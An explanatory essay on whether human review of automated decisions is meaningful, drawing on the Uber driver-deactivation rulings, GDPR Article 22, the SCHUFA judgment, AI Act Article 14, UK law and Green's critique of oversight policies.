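The Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard much the same explanation and wanted evidence for it. Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court found that Uber had failed to show how the staff influenced the outcome, though it did not establish that they had clicked through without looking. Nothing suggested that anyone had contacted three of the drivers before closing their accounts.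 According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków risk team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible enough. It makes sense to look for an interview, because a driver accused of taking a needless detour can explain that a road was closed. But an interview is indirect evidence, since staff could interview every driver and still close every account.

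Uber also argued that explaining its fraud detection would reveal trade secrets and help people evade it. The court held that this did not justify withholding everything, and ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors the software used and roughly how much each counted. Six months later a judge found that Uber had not complied in two of the cases, and penalties had reached €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. The union says Uber had sent more information about its human review but none about the automated part.

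### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The ruling applied Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) traces the rule, sometimes called the Kafka provision, to a French law of 1978, and notes that the EU's earlier version had little practical effect.

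The prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Most automated systems supplement human judgement, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that these appear to escape it. If any signature were enough, a company could avoid the rule by paying someone to approve outputs without reviewing them. To prevent this, European regulators' guidelines count human involvement only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*.

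In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a decisive score counts as an automated decision even if the lender's employee had real power to decide otherwise.

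Under the judgment, the employee's behaviour therefore matters as well as their powers. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives a British example of how far powers and behaviour can differ. From 2017, police in Durham used a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but often followed the program's recommendation.

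However, often agreeing with a machine does not prove that people have stopped thinking, since the machine may usually be right. A court could learn more from cases where a lender's score was clearly wrong, for example because the file mixed up two people with the same name. If staff noticed most of these errors, they were making the decisions themselves.

Article 22 also affects drivers' right to an explanation. The Amsterdam court held that drivers have a right to an explanation of the software only if the decision was fully automated, so the fourth driver's request for information failed too. On this reading, a company that introduces a genuine human review gives drivers a better chance of a fair decision but takes away their right to learn why the software flagged them. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was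 not fully automated. The AI Act has since created a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems.

A much larger penalty followed for decisions that allegedly involved no human. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer ratings.

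Uber disputes part of that. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

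Some automated systems make too many decisions for people to approve each one. In a collective claim described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV and Uber Technologies Inc*, drivers' representatives argue that Uber also breaches Article 22 when software chooses which driver to offer each ride and sets the pay. If they win, Uber could hardly have staff review every ride, so it would have to qualify for one of the exceptions or change how the system works.

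### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer must also enable the overseer to do five things, as appropriate to the circumstances. Not all the cases in the last column involved high-risk systems under the Act, but they show how each ability can fall short.

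| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Where this proved difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Only 18 of 48 people in the heart-sound experiment reported the AI's decline when asked |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with coding agents were more likely to approve actions without close review |
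| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Air France 447's stall warning stopped when the stall was at its worst |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Anthropic's testers could refuse any command but approved 86% of the dangerous ones |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | The safety driver in Tempe had a working brake but looked up about a second before impact |

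Clause (b) requires only awareness, and a person can know about a bias without being able to resist it. Clauses (d) and (e) give the overseer power that the people in those two examples already had. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or a maximum number of cases they may review per hour.

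For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police, migration and border authorities.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22. Someone who monitors a system and can really intervene may do more good than someone who rubber-stamps every output, even though only the second person takes part in each decision. The argument is right about rubber-stamping, but the contrast between the articles is less sharp now that courts check whether human involvement was more than a formality, as in the Uber case. Article 22 also gives a driver a claim after a decision has harmed them, while Article 14 mainly sets out what developers must build beforehand.

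When an overseer accepts a wrong output, it may be hard to tell whether the developer's interface or the workload the employer set caused the mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* suggests that data protection law could make the developer and the organisation using the system jointly responsible.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) reports that most global companies now have until December 2027 to comply. A company that uses AI to reject job applicants in December 2026 therefore has another year to prepare for Article 14, but Article 22 already applies to it.

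### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its rules on solely automated decisions. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explained the change while Parliament was still considering it. Organisations can now make most kinds of solely automated decision if the people affected can make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. These safeguards apply when a significant decision had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

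The stage at which a human becomes involved matters. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on the UK rules, describes three stages: processing someone's data, profiling them, and making the decision. Profiling means using data to assess or predict something about a person, such as their reliability. An official who joins at the last stage may see only the words "high fraud risk", and has little basis for judging that label unless they can go back to the data.

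*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines two ways of involving people when a prediction is uncertain. In selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a warning about its uncertainty. In selective abstention, the system withholds the prediction and the person judges the case unaided. With abstention, people may make real decisions in uncertain cases but approve confident predictions without checking them. The paper concludes that the Act is too vague to settle whether either method is enough. It would be reasonable to judge each decision separately, because careful review of one applicant's case does not help another applicant whose case nobody read.

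Many employers don't realise these rules apply to them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

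Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a stricter position in September 2026, stating that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

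That standard is hard to meet even if reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. Some doctors in the heart-sound experiment decided first and still switched from right answers to wrong ones. Never showing reviewers the machine's answer would protect their independence, but somebody else would then have to settle the disagreements.

The committee also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. The deadline for the government's response has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

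### Human control of weapons

In debates about autonomous weapons, the usual term is "meaningful human control". The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose 2018 account Crick summarises, set two requirements. A system should respond to the relevant human reasons, for example by holding fire when a soldier surrenders. Its actions should also be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility. An officer who approves targets from a list every few seconds may meet neither requirement. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that they had affirmed the need for "human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Defense Department's 2023 Directive 3000.09 required autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".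 Neither phrase specifies how much the person must know or how long they must have to decide.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) objects to relying on such rules at all. It reviews 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that they often require people to do what, according to the evidence, they cannot do reliably. The promise of oversight may also falsely reassure the public about a flawed system and make the system easier for a government to adopt.

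The experiments with permission prompts, heart sounds and mammograms support his doubts about what human overseers can do. His claim about false reassurance is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected if they could not promise a human check. EDPS describes a suggestive case. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Such a group lets an agency cite outside experts even if it ignores their advice.

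Green would instead require evidence before deployment. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Under a similar requirement, Uber would have had to test its risk team on fraud alerts with known answers before letting the team close real accounts. If reviewers rejected hardly any of the false alerts, Uber would have had to redesign the process or stop using the software for this purpose.

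This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system and has the best access to the evidence. But a test before launch can go out of date when the software changes or the reviewers tire, so the organisation would have to repeat it. The requirement could also delay a system that is better than the officials it would replace, who may never have been tested themselves. A fair test would compare the new arrangement with the existing one.

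### Reasons other than accuracy

Green's objection is strongest when the person is there to catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof and colleagues point out that people can have other roles, such as justifying a decision, taking responsibility for it or slowing the process down.

A driver who loses an account may reasonably want somebody to answer for it. A person, unlike a program, can be disciplined or made to testify in court. This is a good argument for naming someone responsible, though not necessarily the reviewer. A reviewer with no means of recognising a false alert would only be a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The manager who bought the software and set each reviewer's caseload had more control over the result.

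A human decision can also provide a route of appeal. In Green's review, 12 of the 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions explicitly give people a right to human intervention, often after the decision. Human review at that stage has a practical advantage. Suppose software closes 1,000 drivers' accounts, 50 of them wrongly. If 40 of the innocent drivers and 60 of the guilty ones appeal, the reviewer has 100 cases to check instead of 1,000, and 40% of them are wrongful closures, compared with 5% of all closures.

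| | Cases to review | Wrong closures among them | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every closure | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Review only appeals | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The reviewer of appeals has a tenth of the work and sees errors eight times as often, which makes them easier to find. The driver also supplies information that the software lacked. But in this example, ten innocent drivers never appeal, perhaps because nobody told them that software was involved. Drivers who win their appeals still lose income while they wait. Nobody appeals when the software wrongly clears a fraudulent driver, so appeals cannot replace other checks for those mistakes.

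The argument from dignity is that someone subject to a serious decision is entitled to have another person listen to them, consider their reasons and reply, much as a defendant is entitled to address a court. This could justify having a human decide even if the human is no more accurate than the machine.

A human decision is harder to defend if it is less accurate than the software's. Suppose software wrongly closes the accounts of 2% of the drivers it investigates, and a human panel does so for 3%. For every 1,000 drivers investigated, the panel would wrongly close ten more accounts. Some people would accept those extra errors in exchange for a proper hearing, but the ten drivers might not. Letting each driver choose between the panel and the software would respect their dignity without imposing the extra risk on anyone who did not want it. In cancer screening, where extra errors could lead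 to deaths, it may be better to let the more accurate system read the scan and have a doctor explain the result.

The dignity argument does not support rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who never reads the driver's reply has not listened to them. It does support the interview that decided the fourth driver's case in Amsterdam, as long as the interviewer was willing to change the decision.

### Evidence that a review is real

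None of these laws states how many errors a reviewer must catch, but an organisation that wants to show its reviews are more than symbolic can keep better evidence than Uber produced in Amsterdam.

Time per case is the easiest thing to record. Suppose ten reviewers, each working 40 hours a week, receive 2,000 fraud alerts a week, and two of them must judge each alert. That makes 4,000 reviews in 400 hours, or six minutes each. Six minutes may be enough to read the record of a trip, but rarely to phone the driver and check the answer. Ample time shows only that a careful review was possible, so a log of which documents the reviewer opened would also be useful.

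The reversal rate is the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. Like the approval rate, it is weak evidence by itself, so the organisation should compare reversals with the results of independent audits and with successful appeals.

Catch rates come closest to measuring whether the reviewers recognise mistakes. Uber could have measured them by mixing false alerts and known cases of fraud into the reviewers' usual alerts. It should also have tested its reviewers in pairs. If each reviewer recognises 30% of false alerts and their mistakes are unrelated, a rule that both must agree before closing an account would stop 51% (1 − 0.7²). If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always goes along with it, the pair stops only 30%, the same as one reviewer alone.

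Evidence that reviewers have the authority to refuse has to come from what happened after they refused. The EDPS warns that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Records could show how often managers reversed refusals, and whether reviewers with more refusals missed their targets or lost bonuses. A reviewer who needs a manager's permission to keep an account open does not have the power to decide, however carefully they read the file.

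When staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the EDPS recommends that the organisation presume the system is deciding by itself and safeguard people accordingly. For Uber's drivers, that could have meant a warning, an explanation and a chance to reply before the company closed their accounts.
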